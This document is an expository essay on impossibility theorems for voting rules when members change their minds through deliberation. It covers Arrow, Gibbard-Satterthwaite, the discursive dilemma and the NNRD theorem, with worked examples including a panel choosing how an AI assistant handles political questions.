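# Impossibility results for aggregating stakeholder judgements that change under deliberation

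## What is being aggregated, and what does deliberation change?

Social choice theory is the study of how groups combine their members' opinions into one decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* traces the field to eighteenth-century France, where Nicolas de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda defended rival ways of counting votes. Its modern form comes from the economist Kenneth Arrow, who in 1951 asked which of all possible voting methods meet a few basic standards, rather than comparing particular methods. Most of the theory treats opinions as fixed before a method combines them. In real committees, courts and assemblies, people usually talk first, and some change their minds. A smaller body of work, most of it published since 2010, examines what happens to these methods when opinions change.

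Aggregation also happens without a vote. A reward model is trained on human comparisons of AI outputs to score new outputs and guide the training of an AI system. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that when the people making the comparisons fundamentally disagree about what a good output is, fitting a single set of scores to their answers is a form of preference aggregation.

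### First talk, then vote

The political theorist Robert Goodin sums up the usual order of events as "first talk, then vote". In *Innovating Democracy*, Goodin (2008) concludes that talk is a good way of discovering things but a poor way of deciding them. Members therefore deliberate first, giving one another reasons, and may revise their views. A method settled in advance then combines the views they hold at the end.

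Suppose a company asks a panel of three stakeholders, Ada, Ben and Cleo, to choose among three policies for how its AI assistant handles questions on contested political issues. Under *answer*, the assistant gives the conclusion that the evidence best supports. Under *balance*, it sets out the main positions and picks none. Under *decline*, it refers the user to other sources. Cleo would like the assistant to stay out of politics, but thinks that if it must speak, *answer* is better than *balance* because *balance* puts weak arguments beside strong ones. In the discussion, Ben replies that straight answers from one assistant would push millions of users towards the same views. Cleo still ranks *decline* first, but now ranks *balance* second.

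| | Ada | Ben | Cleo before | Cleo after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | answer | balance | decline | decline |
| Second choice | balance | decline | answer | balance |
| Third choice | decline | answer | balance | answer |

A *profile* is the full list of members' rankings at one time, and a *social choice rule* is a function that takes a profile and returns the option chosen for the group. Deliberation has changed this panel's profile but not the rule. Ben is a *persuader* because Cleo moved toward his view.

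The panel can compare the policies two at a time and let the majority decide each pair. Before the discussion, Ada and Cleo prefer *answer* to *balance*, Ada and Ben prefer *balance* to *decline*, and Ben and Cleo prefer *decline* to *answer*. Every policy therefore loses to another by two votes to one. This is a majority cycle, or Condorcet's paradox, in which the majority's preferences don't form a ranking even though each member's do. After the discussion, *balance* is the clear winner because it beats *answer* with the votes of Ben and Cleo, and *decline* with those of Ada and Ben.

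Discussion does not in itself guarantee an improvement. If Cleo had started with the later ranking and Ada had argued Cleo into the earlier one, their discussion would have produced the cycle.

### Why discussion does not replace voting

If deliberation reliably ended in agreement, there would be little left to aggregate. The classic statement of this hope, in Elster (1986), *The Market and the Forum*, is that a group could do without any method of combining its members' views, because "rational discussion would tend to produce unanimous preferences". The line comes from Elster's deliberately stylised account of the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, though later writers often quote it and it is easy to mistake for Elster's own prediction. Elster largely sympathised with the view but raised seven objections to it.

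The argument for unanimity has two steps. First, people in a public debate cannot defend a policy by saying only that it suits them, so they have to appeal to the common good. Second, people who keep appealing to the common good will eventually come to care about it. Elster doubts this argument, first because reasonable people may hold different ultimate values, in which case even unlimited discussion might not bring them to agreement. Time for discussion is also always limited, and often shortest on the issues that matter most. Some differences will therefore remain when the group has to act, and it will need a way to add up votes. Elster concludes that changing preferences through debate can supplement aggregation but never replace it.

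Another objection is that people sometimes change their real preferences because they see which way the majority is going. Elster would therefore have more confidence in a democratic decision that a minority opposed than in a unanimous one.

Later experience has mostly confirmed the doubts. List (2017), in *Democratic Deliberation and Social Choice*, reviews the evidence from Deliberative Polls, in which organisers interview between 130 and 350 randomly chosen members of the public, give them balanced briefing materials, bring them together for a weekend of discussion and then ask them the same questions again. Participants tend to change their opinions and become better informed, but they do not normally reach unanimity. Very few organisations run on pure consensus either; the Quakers are the usual example of one that does. A determined defender of Habermas could set the polls aside, because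 a weekend's discussion does not test what ideal speakers would agree on given unlimited time, but a weekend is already generous for an actual panel.

Theorists of democracy have also moved away from treating consensus as the main goal. Cozic and Roy (2024), in their *Introduction* to a journal issue on deliberation and aggregation, describe a "first wave" of theories that made consensus central to legitimate decisions, and a "second wave" that turned to other matters, such as who gets included and whose perspective counts. Some in the second wave argue that aiming at consensus is unrealistic and can do harm. When consensus is no longer the main goal, some form of voting returns, and the older theorems on what voting can do become relevant again.

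### Arrow, Gibbard and Satterthwaite

The case for simple majority voting is good when there are only two options, but problems arise with a third. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that, for two options, it is the only method that works for every possible profile of votes, treats all voters alike, treats both options alike and responds positively when someone switches sides.

Arrow considered methods that return a whole ranking for the group and not merely a winner. A full ranking is useful in practice because, as Elster notes, the top option may turn out not to be available. Arrow asked for five things:

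- *Universal domain*: the method accepts every possible profile of complete and transitive rankings. A ranking is complete if it compares every pair of options, and transitive if whoever puts x at least as high as y, and y at least as high as z, also puts x at least as high as z.
- *Ordering*: the group's ranking is complete and transitive too.
- *Weak Pareto*: if everyone prefers x to y, the group ranks x above y.
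- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: the group's ranking of x against y depends only on how the members rank x against y.
- *Non-dictatorship*: there is no member whose every strict preference becomes the group's preference whatever the others think.

Arrow's theorem shows that no method satisfies all five of Arrow's conditions for a finite group of two or more people choosing among three or more options. Pairwise majority voting satisfies all of them except ordering, because it can produce cycles. The Borda count ranks options by the number of pairwise comparisons they win, summed over all members. It never produces a cycle, but it violates independence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a worked example with fifteen voters and four options.

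| | Voter 1 | Voters 2 to 7 | Voters 8 to 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | y | x | z |
| Second choice | x | z | x |
| Third choice | z | w | y |
| Fourth choice | w | y | w |

Each ballot gives four points to the option in first place, three to the second, two to the third and one to the fourth. (This yields the same order as counting pairwise wins on each ballot, since first place beats three other options, second place beats two, and so on.) Option z wins with 52 points, and x has 51. If voter 1 instead ranks x first, then y, w and z, x gains a point and z loses one, so x wins by 52 to 51. Voter 1 puts x above z on both ballots and nobody else has changed anything, so the group's order of x and z has flipped because of where voter 1 put y and w.

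Voter 1 truly prefers x to z, so they could get a better result by submitting the second ballot even if it is a lie. A rule is *strategy-proof* if no member can ever gain by reporting a false ranking, and the Borda count is not. Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 proved that this flaw is general. Their theorem is about social choice rules, which return a winner rather than a ranking. If a strategy-proof rule accepts every possible profile, always returns exactly one winner, and lets each of at least three options win at some profile, then it has a *dictator*, a member whose first choice among the options that can win is always the group's choice.

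The theorem does not require weak Pareto. For a social choice rule, weak Pareto means that if everyone prefers x to y, the rule does not choose y. This condition will be important later.

A group can ensure that nobody gains by lying if it draws the winner at random, giving each option a chance equal to its share of first choices. Elster mentions this lottery as the one alternative to dictatorship, but it will sometimes select an option with very little support. Others doubt that strategy-proofness matters so much, because a manipulator needs detailed knowledge of everyone else's ranking and enough computing power to use it, and voters generally have neither. This objection is fair for a large electorate but weaker for a panel whose members have just spent two days explaining their views to one another, since they know roughly how everyone will vote.

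Lying and deliberating are also more closely related, because the outcome under a social choice rule depends only on the rankings that members submit. If voter 1 had listened to the others and sincerely come to hold the ranking on the second ballot, the winner would still have changed from z to x. So a theorem about how false reports can change an outcome also applies, in part, to honest changes of mind.

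### Judgements on connected propositions

Many groups accept or reject propositions instead of ranking options. For example, a court has to find whether someone broke a contract, and a scientific panel has to report what it believes. A *judgement* is the acceptance or rejection of a proposition, with no degrees in between. The *agenda* is the set of propositions before the group, and a member's *judgement set* consists of the propositions on the agenda that the member accepts. A profile lists one judgement set for each member. These problems are hard because the propositions are logically connected, so accepting some of them commits a person to accepting or rejecting others.

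*Group communication and the transformation of judgments* (List 2011) uses the example of a panel of three climate experts. Proposition *a* is that global carbon dioxide emissions are above 30,000 million metric tons of carbon a year. Proposition *b* is that the global temperature will rise by at least 1.5°C by 2030. The conditional *if a then b* is that emissions above the threshold will cause a rise of that size.

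| | a | if a then b | b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| Expert 2 | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| Expert 3 | rejects | accepts | rejects |
| Majority | accepts | accepts | rejects |

Each expert's judgements are consistent. Expert 2 thinks emissions are high but doubts the link to temperature, while expert 3 believes in the link but thinks emissions are lower. But the majority accepts *a*, *if a then b*, and *not b*, which cannot all be true. A different pair of experts makes up the majority on each proposition, and no expert holds all three judgements that the panel would have to publish. Philosophers call this the *discursive dilemma*.

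Any two of the propositions *a*, *if a then b* and *not b* can be true together, but all three cannot. *The theory of judgment aggregation* (List, 2011), a review of the field, explains that majority voting can produce inconsistent judgments as soon as an agenda contains a set like this, with three or more members, that is inconsistent as a whole but becomes consistent when any one member is removed. The majority cycle also involves such a set. An orderly ranking can include any two of "*answer* is better than *balance*", "*balance* is better than *decline*" and "*decline* is better than *answer*", but not all three. A majority accepts each of them in Ada, Ben and Cleo's first profile.

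*Aggregating sets of judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) gives a starker example. Three employees who own their company must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They agree that they should do so only if the danger is serious, the device works and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee rejects a different one of these premises and accepts the other two. So all three oppose the sacrifice, even though each premise has the support of two of them. List and Pettit suppose that the employees have already had "appropriate dialogue and deliberation", so this conflict remains after they have talked.

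Could some method other than majority voting do better? List and Pettit's theorem gives a negative answer for any method that keeps three features of majority voting. The group has at least two members, and its agenda contains at least two basic propositions P and Q, the compound "P and Q", and the negation of that compound. The conditions are these:

- *Universal domain*: the method accepts every profile in which each member's judgement set is complete (it contains each proposition on the agenda or its negation), consistent (never both) and deductively closed (it contains whatever on the agenda follows from it).
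- *Anonymity*: it makes no difference which member holds which judgement set.
- *Systematicity*: the group's judgement on a proposition depends only on the members' judgements on that proposition, and it depends on them in the same way for every proposition.

No method that meets all three conditions always produces a complete, consistent and deductively closed group judgement set. That statement of the theorem uses an agenda with "and", but List's review restates it for agendas with "or" or "if-then" instead, so it also applies to the climate panel.

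The panel could get out of its difficulty in several ways, each with a drawback. It could adopt expert 1's views as its own, which gives up anonymity. It could accept only what all three experts accept, but then it would have nothing to report on any of the propositions. Or it could vote on *a* and on *if a then b* and deduce *b*, but then it would announce a temperature rise that two of its three experts do not expect. That last method gives up systematicity, which List and Pettit concede is a demanding condition. Systematicity has two parts. The first is *independence*: the result on a proposition depends only on members' judgements on that proposition. The second is that every proposition gets the same treatment, and one can reasonably ask why a measurement of emissions and a forecast of temperature should. Later theorems show that dropping the second part may help little. On agendas whose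 propositions have rich enough connections, including the rankings of three or more options, a method that satisfies independence, accepts every profile, always yields complete and consistent results and respects complete agreement must be a dictatorship. Arrow's theorem follows as a special case.

### Three questions about changed minds

Each of these theorems takes a profile as given, and none addresses deliberation. Once members can change their minds, three further questions arise. An answer to one is easily mistaken for an answer to another, because all three concern "deliberation and aggregation".

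Under some voting rules, Ben can get a worse result by winning Cleo over before the panel votes than by staying silent. Adachi, Chung and Kurihara (2023), in *(The Impossibility of) Deliberation-Consistent Social Choice*, hold that a good rule prevents this at least in part. Their axiom NNRD requires that a rule not leave every successful persuader worse off than without the persuasion. The axiom takes the change of mind as given and compares the rule's results at two profiles, one with the change and one without it.

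*How may members change their minds?* This question arises even if the group never votes. Three experts may hold different judgements after a discussion than they did before it, and we can ask what conditions a reasonable process of revision should meet. List treats such a process as a function that turns one profile into another, without producing a collective verdict.

Suppose new measurements establish that *a* is true after the climate panel has published its conclusions. The panel could revise those conclusions directly, or each expert could revise privately and the panel could then combine the three revised judgement sets from scratch. Ideally, both routes would produce the same conclusions. Franz Dietrich and Christian List have shown, in work that Cozic and Roy summarise, that when the propositions are logically connected, no method guarantees this while also satisfying some intuitively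 desirable requirements.

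## Can a voting rule leave people worse off for persuading others?

Under several common voting rules, people can end up worse off because they persuaded others. The simplest case is plurality voting, in which each member votes for one option and the option with the most votes wins. Suppose a committee of ten has to choose among options A, B and C, and everyone votes for their true first choice.

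| Ranking | Members before discussion | Members after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 1 | 3 |
| B, A, C | 5 | 3 |
| C, B, A | 4 | 4 |
| Winner | B | C |

Before the discussion, B wins with five votes to C's four and A's one. A's lone supporter, who ranks the options A, B, C, then persuades two of B's supporters to adopt that ranking. C now wins with four votes, against three each for A and B, so the persuader ends up with their last choice instead of their second.

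Nobody on this committee thinks better of C after the discussion. The same six of the ten members prefer both A and B to C before and after it. C wins only because those six now split their votes more evenly between A and B. If the persuader had convinced four colleagues instead of two, A would have won by five votes to C's four. The harm comes from convincing some colleagues but too few, and people who start an argument don't know how many others it will convince.

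### The axiom and the case for it

The axiom NNRD ("Non-Negative Response toward Successful Deliberation") rules out results like this one. Adachi and colleagues also use "Democratic" in place of "Successful". A rule violates the axiom if everyone who persuaded somebody prefers the result the rule would have given without the persuasion.

Waseda University's *Novel Challenges to the Interaction between “Deliberation” and “Voting”* (2023), a press release on the theorem, illustrates the problem with a choice between a park and a road. Without discussion, the vote selects the park. After the park's supporters persuade some of the others, the vote selects the road. Majority voting could not produce this reversal with only these two options, because every convert would add a vote for the park. With a third option, votes can split as they did in the committee of ten.

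The axiom protects persuaders only as a group. It forbids a rule to harm "everybody who has successfully persuaded others", so a rule complies as long as at least one persuader ends up no worse off. This limit is sensible because when two rival camps both win converts, one of them will often be disappointed whatever the rule. The press release describes the axiom more loosely, as if any disadvantage to persuaders counted against a rule, which would be a much stronger requirement.

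Adachi and colleagues argue that a voting rule should protect persuaders because people who can lose by persuading others have a reason to keep their arguments to themselves, which defeats the purpose of holding a discussion before the vote. The argument works best where members can foresee the harm. A voter in a national election rarely can, but in a committee of ten whose members have already said which way they lean, the supporter of A can count the votes.

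The researchers' comments in the press release suggest another reason, which does not depend on foresight. They argue that even a successful deliberation is futile if its success doesn't carry over into the vote. This seems right for the committee of ten, where the only argument that changed anyone's mind favoured A over B but led to C being elected.

The two converts could avoid this outcome by continuing to vote for B, which would then win as before. They would do better that way, since they now rank C last. But they would have to vote as if nobody had persuaded them, so the discussion would have had no effect on the result.

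A more serious doubt is that a rule satisfying NNRD must protect persuaders from ending up worse off even when their arguments were bad, because a social choice rule takes in only rankings and can't tell why members changed their minds. Someone who thinks groups often talk themselves into mistakes might therefore welcome a rule that sometimes fails to reward persuasion, but plurality voting doesn't protect against bad arguments, because how it splits votes doesn't depend on how good the arguments were.

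### Instant-runoff voting

Under instant-runoff voting, members rank all the options. If no option has more than half of the first places, the one with the fewest drops out, and each of its ballots passes to the next remaining option on that ballot. This continues until one option has a majority. The method reduces vote splitting, but it can still leave members worse off for persuading others, as the following example with seventeen members shows.

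| Ranking | Members before discussion | Members after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 6 | 8 |
| C, A, B | 5 | 5 |
| B, C, A | 4 | 4 |
| B, A, C | 2 | 0 |
| Winner | A | C |

At first A and B have six first places each and C has five. C drops out, its five ballots pass to A, and A beats B by 11 to 6. If A's six supporters convince the two members in the last row to adopt the ranking A, B, C, then A has eight first places, C five and B four. B now drops out, its four ballots pass to C, and C beats A by 9 to 8. By persuading those two members, A's original supporters have changed the winner from their first choice to their last.

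*The Australian Vote* (2025), an analysis of the same method, explains how extra support can make a winner lose. If the added votes come from the rival the winner would have beaten in the final round, that rival may fall behind a third candidate, and the winner then faces the third candidate instead. Here A would have beaten B but loses to C.

A voting rule that can leave people worse off for persuading others fails monotonicity. A rule is monotonic if raising the winning option in some members' rankings, while leaving everything else the same, never makes that option lose. In *Monotonicity violations under plurality with a runoff*, Keskin, Sanver and Tosunlu (2022) make a similar complaint to the one behind NNRD. They point out that if extra support can make a candidate lose, it is unclear whether the candidate should try to convince voters at all. They study elections in which the top two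 candidates go to a second round, which is equivalent to instant-runoff voting when there are three candidates.

They also work out when a leading candidate is at risk from winning over supporters of the runner-up. The number of converts has to exceed the runner-up's lead over the third candidate, so that the third candidate reaches the final, but be too small to give the leader an outright majority. In the group of seventeen, B leads C by one vote and A is three votes short of a majority, so two is the only harmful number of converts.

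Keskin and colleagues looked for this problem in the ten French presidential elections from 1965 to 2017. In eight of them, a shift of votes to the eventual winner could have changed which two candidates reached the runoff. They judge that the winner would still have won six of the eight. That leaves 2002 and 2007 as elections the winner might have lost, which is enough to take the problem seriously. In 2002 Jacques Chirac led the first round with 19.9% of the vote, ahead of Jean-Marie Le Pen with 16.9% and Lionel Jospin with 16.2%, and then beat Le Pen in the runoff with 82%. If one voter in a hundred had moved from Le Pen to Chirac in the first round, Chirac would have faced Jospin instead. French ballots record only one choice per round, so any conclusion about who would have won these alternative runoffs relies on opinion polls and political judgement.

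A monotonic rule can violate NNRD too. Plurality voting is monotonic because a winning option still wins if more voters rank it first. But the persuader in the committee of ten was arguing for A, which was losing, and monotonicity does not cover that case.

A defender of instant-runoff voting could say that C's victory among the seventeen is not clearly wrong. Nine of them preferred C to A from the start. The majority preferences also form a cycle both before and after the discussion, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, so whichever option wins, a majority prefers another. This is a fair defence of C as an outcome but a poor one of the change from A to C, since all that happened in between was that two people came to like A more.

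### The theorem

Adachi and colleagues (*American Journal of Political Science*, 2024) prove that no voting rule, whether plurality, instant-runoff or any other, can avoid this problem while also meeting two other axioms.

- *Weak Pareto*: if everyone prefers x to y, the rule does not choose y. The axiom expresses respect for unanimous preferences, which the authors call "a very minimal notion of popular sovereignty".
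- *No Universal Vetoer*: no member always gets their first or second choice, whatever the others prefer. A member with this guarantee is a universal vetoer. The axiom expresses political equality, because it keeps a rule from giving one person too much arbitrary power.

The theorem is that no social choice rule satisfies NNRD, weak Pareto and No Universal Vetoer together.

The word "vetoer" fits best when there are three options. Someone who always gets their first or second choice can then block any one option by ranking it last. With two options, everyone always gets their first or second choice, so the axiom is of interest only for three or more. With ten options, a universal vetoer is far more powerful than the name suggests, because their eight lowest-ranked options can never win.

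No Universal Vetoer is a much weaker condition than full equality. A committee of ten that gives its chair two votes under plurality voting does not treat its members alike, but it satisfies the condition because the chair can still end up with their last choice. A rule that does treat members alike cannot have a universal vetoer in a group of three or more. If one member were guaranteed to avoid their last choice, every member would be, and three members who each ranked a different one of three options last would block all of them.

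Therefore, in any such group, a rule that treats members alike and satisfies weak Pareto must violate NNRD in at least one case. Plurality voting is one such rule, since its winner is always somebody's first choice and so cannot be an option that everyone likes less than another. The Borda count is another. But a single pair of profiles is enough to violate an axiom, so the theorem doesn't show how often or how badly a rule will fail. A committee choosing a rule still has reason to compare rules on those points.

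Adachi and colleagues show that relaxing either weak Pareto or No Universal Vetoer removes the conflict, though each change gives up something of democratic value.

In *A Formal Theory of Democratic Deliberation*, Chung and Duggan (2020) recall that the older impossibility theorems inspired many democratic theorists to argue that voting alone cannot fully justify a collective decision. These theorists hoped deliberation would supply the missing justification. The theorem is a setback for that hope because NNRD adds a new demand on the voting rule used after deliberation.

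### Why strategy-proof rules protect persuaders

Strategy-proof rules never harm persuaders in this way. Adachi and colleagues prove in their Proposition 1 that every such rule satisfies NNRD. For the simplest case, suppose that Ben persuades Cleo to adopt his whole ranking, nobody else's ranking changes, and the outcome moves from x to y.

1. Cleo now sincerely holds Ben's ranking. By falsely reporting the old one, Cleo could bring back x.
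2. Under a strategy-proof rule nobody gains from a false report. So by Cleo's new ranking, y must be at least as good as x.
3. Cleo's new ranking is also Ben's. Therefore Ben likes y at least as much as x, and persuading Cleo has not left Ben worse off.

If several people adopt Ben's ranking, the same reasoning applies to each of them in turn.

A similar argument covers partial persuasion. Assume that rankings have no ties, and that Cleo changes sides on some pairs of options, always to agree with Ben, but still disagrees with Ben about others. Suppose again that the outcome moves from x to y. Cleo's old ranking must have put x above y, or Cleo could have gained earlier by falsely reporting the new ranking. Cleo's new ranking must put y above x, or Cleo could gain now by reporting the old one. So Cleo has changed sides on x and y, and because Cleo only changes sides to agree with Ben, Ben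 also prefers y to x.

The argument can also be used in reverse, to test whether a rule can be manipulated. Whenever a rule harms a persuader whose ranking others have adopted, the converts are also worse off by their new ranking, and together they could undo the harm by voting as they would have before they were persuaded. The two converts on the committee of ten are in this position.

NNRD is weaker than strategy-proofness because it covers fewer changes. Someone who lies may submit any ranking at all, whereas NNRD concerns only changes that bring one member closer to another. This difference gives the theorem much of its interest. Since the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem leaves only dictatorships once three options can win, a group might have hoped to do better by settling for the weaker condition. (Dictatorship is also avoidable if members' rankings are single-peaked, meaning that all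 options lie on one line and each member likes them less the further they lie from that member's favourite. Choosing the median favourite is then strategy-proof.)

| | Gibbard-Satterthwaite | Adachi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Incentives | Strategy-proofness | NNRD, which is weaker |
| Unanimity | Top unanimity | Weak Pareto, which is stronger |
| Equality | No dictator | No universal vetoer, which is stronger |

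Top unanimity means that if everyone ranks x first, the rule chooses x. This guarantees that every option wins at some profile. The lecture notes *Gibbard Satterthwaite theorem* (2026) use the same condition under the name "unanimity". The No Universal Vetoer condition is stronger than the ban on dictators. Every dictator is a universal vetoer, because a dictator always gets their first choice, but a universal vetoer may sometimes get only their second choice and so not be a dictator.

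Neither theorem follows directly from the other. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem does not apply to a rule that satisfies NNRD but that voters can manipulate by lying. The theorem on deliberation shows that a strategy-proof rule satisfying weak Pareto must have a universal vetoer, but proving that this person is a dictator takes further work.

The difference between top unanimity and weak Pareto doesn't matter much for strategy-proof rules, because a strategy-proof rule that satisfies top unanimity must also satisfy weak Pareto. Suppose that everyone prefers x to y but a strategy-proof rule chooses y. Let the members switch, one at a time, to a ranking with x first and y second. The outcome must remain y at every step. If a switch changed it to x, the member who switched could have gained by falsely reporting the new ranking, since this member already preferred x to y. If a switch changed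 it to some third option, the member would now rank that option below y and could gain by reporting the old ranking. Once everyone has switched, they all rank x first but the rule still chooses y, which violates top unanimity.

This reasoning doesn't apply to NNRD, where members need not be moving toward anyone's view. Weak Pareto then adds a substantive requirement to top unanimity, and a group can reasonably ask whether to require it.

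### Moving part of the way

In the plurality and instant-runoff examples, the converts adopt the persuader's whole ranking, but persuasion is often less complete. Ben's argument on the three-member panel led Cleo to rank *balance* above *answer*, but Cleo still ranked *decline* first. NNRD covers both kinds of change because it applies whenever members change their preferences "toward" those of others. On one natural reading, a member moves toward Ben if they now agree with Ben on every pair of options whose order they reversed.

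On this reading, it can be hard to tell who the persuaders are. The two converts in the group of seventeen changed only their order of A and B. The five members with the ranking C, A, B also prefer A to B, so the converts moved toward them too, whether or not any of the five spoke. C wins, and it is the five's first choice. If they count as persuaders, not every persuader is worse off, and the example is no longer a violation.

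Having the two converts start from B, C, A instead of B, A, C fixes this. All the vote counts stay the same, and C still wins after the discussion. But the converts now also change sides on A and C, and on that pair they move away from the five, so A's six supporters are the only persuaders. Keskin and colleagues use an example of this form with 93 voters, four converts and a final result of 47 to 46. The plurality example needs no such change, because only one member of the committee of ten initially preferred A to B.

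Partial moves also matter for the theorem itself. If NNRD applied only when someone adopts another member's whole ranking, a group of three could satisfy it together with weak Pareto and equal treatment. The following rule would do:

- If two or more members share a ranking, choose the option at the top of it.
- Otherwise, set aside every option that all three members like less than some other option, and choose the alphabetically first of the rest.

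When one of the three members adopts another's ranking, the rule picks the first choice in that ranking, so the persuader cannot be worse off. The rule never chooses an option when everyone prefers the same alternative, and its choice doesn't depend on which member holds which ranking. No member is a universal vetoer, because two members who share a ranking get their first choice even if the third ranks it last.

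The rule is not strategy-proof. Ada, Ben and Cleo's original rankings all differ, and the rule returns *answer*, which Ben ranks last. Ben could get *decline* instead by falsely reporting Cleo's ranking. So even in a small group, protecting people who completely persuade someone else is easier than removing the incentive to lie.

This rule fails under partial persuasion. Suppose Ada starts with a different ranking from before, and Cleo convinces her that *decline* is the best policy, but she still prefers *balance* to *answer*.

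| | Ada before | Ada after | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | balance | decline | balance | decline |
| Second choice | answer | balance | decline | answer |
| Third choice | decline | answer | answer | balance |

Before the discussion, no two members share a ranking, and there is no pair of options that all three rank the same way. The rule returns *answer*, which is first alphabetically and is Cleo's second choice. After the discussion, still no two members share a ranking, but everyone now prefers *decline* to *answer*, so weak Pareto excludes *answer*. The rule then returns *balance*, the next option alphabetically, which Cleo ranks last. Cleo has persuaded Ada to favour *decline*, Cleo's first choice, and is worse off as a result. Ben does not count as a persuader, because Ada has moved away from Ben's view that *balance* is better than *decline*.

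Choosing alphabetically is crude. Two of the three members now rank *decline* first, and a rule that picked it here would avoid this particular failure. But some rule works for three people if full adoption is the only way they change their views, so any proof that no rule works for them has to rely on partial moves like Ada's.

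## Which rules escape the theorem, and what does each give up?

A group can escape the theorem by giving up any one of its three axioms. Adachi and colleagues prove that weakening either weak Pareto (their Proposition 4) or No Universal Vetoer (Proposition 5) is enough. The group can also use a rule that involves chance, because the theorem covers only rules that return one definite option for each profile. Or it can require the rule to handle only certain profiles, such as single-peaked ones.

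We can test whether a rule satisfies NNRD by assuming that persuaders keep their rankings and that other members move all or part of the way toward those rankings.

### Keeping a default unless everyone agrees

Replacing weak Pareto with top unanimity allows a rule that Waseda University's press release describes. Under this rule, the group fixes a default in advance and keeps it unless every member ranks the same option first.

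Suppose the company's panel uses this rule with *answer* as the default. After the discussion, Ada ranks *answer* first, Ben ranks *balance* first and Cleo ranks *decline* first, so *answer* wins. If Ben then persuades Cleo to adopt his whole ranking, *answer* still wins because Ada still ranks it first, so Ben is no better or worse off. If he also persuades Ada, all three rank *balance* first and *balance* wins.

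The rule never harms persuaders in larger groups either, for two reasons:

- If discussion replaces the default with x, everyone now ranks x first. That includes the persuaders, who could not do better.
- If everyone already ranks x first, persuasion cannot dislodge it. Someone would have to start preferring another option to x, and there is nobody with that view to move toward.

The rule also treats members alike. It has no universal vetoer, because even a member who ranks the default last gets it whenever the members disagree about first place. It gives up weak Pareto, as this profile shows.

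| | Ada | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | balance | balance | decline |
| Second choice | decline | decline | balance |
| Third choice | answer | answer | answer |

All three members think *answer* is the worst policy, yet the rule chooses it. The drawback, according to Adachi and colleagues, is that a group may discover through deliberation that everybody prefers one option to another and still be unable to eliminate the less preferred one. There may sometimes be good reasons to override a unanimous preference, but this rule does so whether or not they exist. Cleo could prevent this outcome by falsely ranking *balance* first, so the rule is not strategy-proof even though it satisfies NNRD.

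The default also becomes harder to remove as the group grows, because a single holdout is enough to keep it, however large the group. Suppose discussion leaves each member with a 90% chance of ranking x first, independently of the others. A group of three would then adopt x 73% of the time, a group of ten 35% of the time, and a group of a hundred about once in 38,000 attempts. The rankings of people who have talked to one another won't be independent, so the true figures would be less extreme.

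This reveals a weakness in NNRD, which rules out persuasion that backfires but doesn't require persuasion to have any effect. The default rule satisfies the axiom mainly because it ignores nearly everything that happens in the discussion. It also gives a good deal of power to whoever picks the default.

Some groups want to keep the status quo unless a reform is a Pareto improvement, meaning that it benefits some members and harms none. Bouton and Llorente-Saguer (2014) analyse such groups when members have private information about the reform, so a good rule has to pool that information as well as protect minorities. They find that majority rule with a right of veto essentially resolves the tension between these aims by combining the advantages of majority rule with those of a unanimity requirement.

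With more than two options, a similar compromise would drop the default whenever everyone prefers another option to it, and let the majority decide if there are two such options. This restores weak Pareto, but persuasion can then backfire.

| Ranking | Members before discussion | Members after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| X, Y, D | 1 | 2 |
| X, D, Y | 1 | 0 |
| Y, X, D | 3 | 3 |
| Winner | X | Y |

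Before the discussion, X is the only option that everyone prefers to D. The member in the first row then convinces the one in the second row that Y is better than D. Now everyone prefers both alternatives to D, and Y beats X by three votes to two. The persuader had their first choice and has talked the group into their second. (The three members who rank Y first also think Y is better than D, and they gain. So this case violates NNRD only if they don't count as persuaders.)

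### Giving one member most of the power

Proposition 5 keeps weak Pareto and instead weakens the equality axiom to exclude only dictators. The following illustration is not from Adachi and colleagues' article. One member, the chair, gets their favourite option after removing any option that all the other members rank last.

Suppose Ada chairs the company's panel and ranks *answer* first, *balance* second and *decline* last. Before the discussion, Ben ranks *answer* last but Cleo ranks it second, so *answer* wins. Then Ben convinces Cleo that *balance* is better than *answer*. Both now rank *answer* last, so *balance*, Ben's first choice, wins. The result would be the same if Cleo had adopted Ben's whole ranking.

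The rule satisfies weak Pareto. When the chair's first choice wins, the chair does not prefer anything to it. When the chair's second choice wins, the only option the chair likes more is one that everybody else ranks last. There are three kinds of persuasion to check for NNRD:

- *The chair persuades another member.* The chair's favourite can only rise in that member's ranking. This may save it from being struck out but can never cause the others to strike it out.
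- *Another member persuades someone other than the chair.* This changes the outcome only if it completes the agreement to strike out the chair's favourite. The persuader then also ranks that option last, and so prefers the new outcome. Persuasion of this kind can't undo such an agreement, because the persuader would have to be someone who ranks the option last.
- *Another member persuades the chair.* The options open to the chair stay the same. If the chair now picks y instead of x, the chair must have changed sides on x and y to agree with the persuader, who therefore prefers y too.

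The chair is not a dictator, because the others can sometimes deny the chair's first choice. But the chair is a universal vetoer, and Adachi and colleagues accept that this conflicts with political equality. In a committee of ten, the chair's favourite could win even if eight of the other members ranked it last and the ninth ranked it second to last. If there are ten options, the other nine members can strike out only one, even acting together.

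Such a rule also changes whom members have reason to persuade. Persuading the chair can settle the matter at once, but persuading anyone else makes no difference unless that person is the only one still blocking a strike. The discussion becomes a way of advising the chair. That may suit an executive who consults a board and takes responsibility for the decision, but it is hard to defend on a panel of equals.

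### Drawing one member at random

A group can keep unanimity and equality if it gives up certainty about the outcome. It can use the lottery on first choices that Elster mentions, which economists call random dictatorship. Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, describes it as drawing one ballot from a hat and choosing its top option. Each of the *n* members has a 1/*n* chance of deciding the outcome. An option that everyone ranks below another is nobody's first choice, so it can never win.

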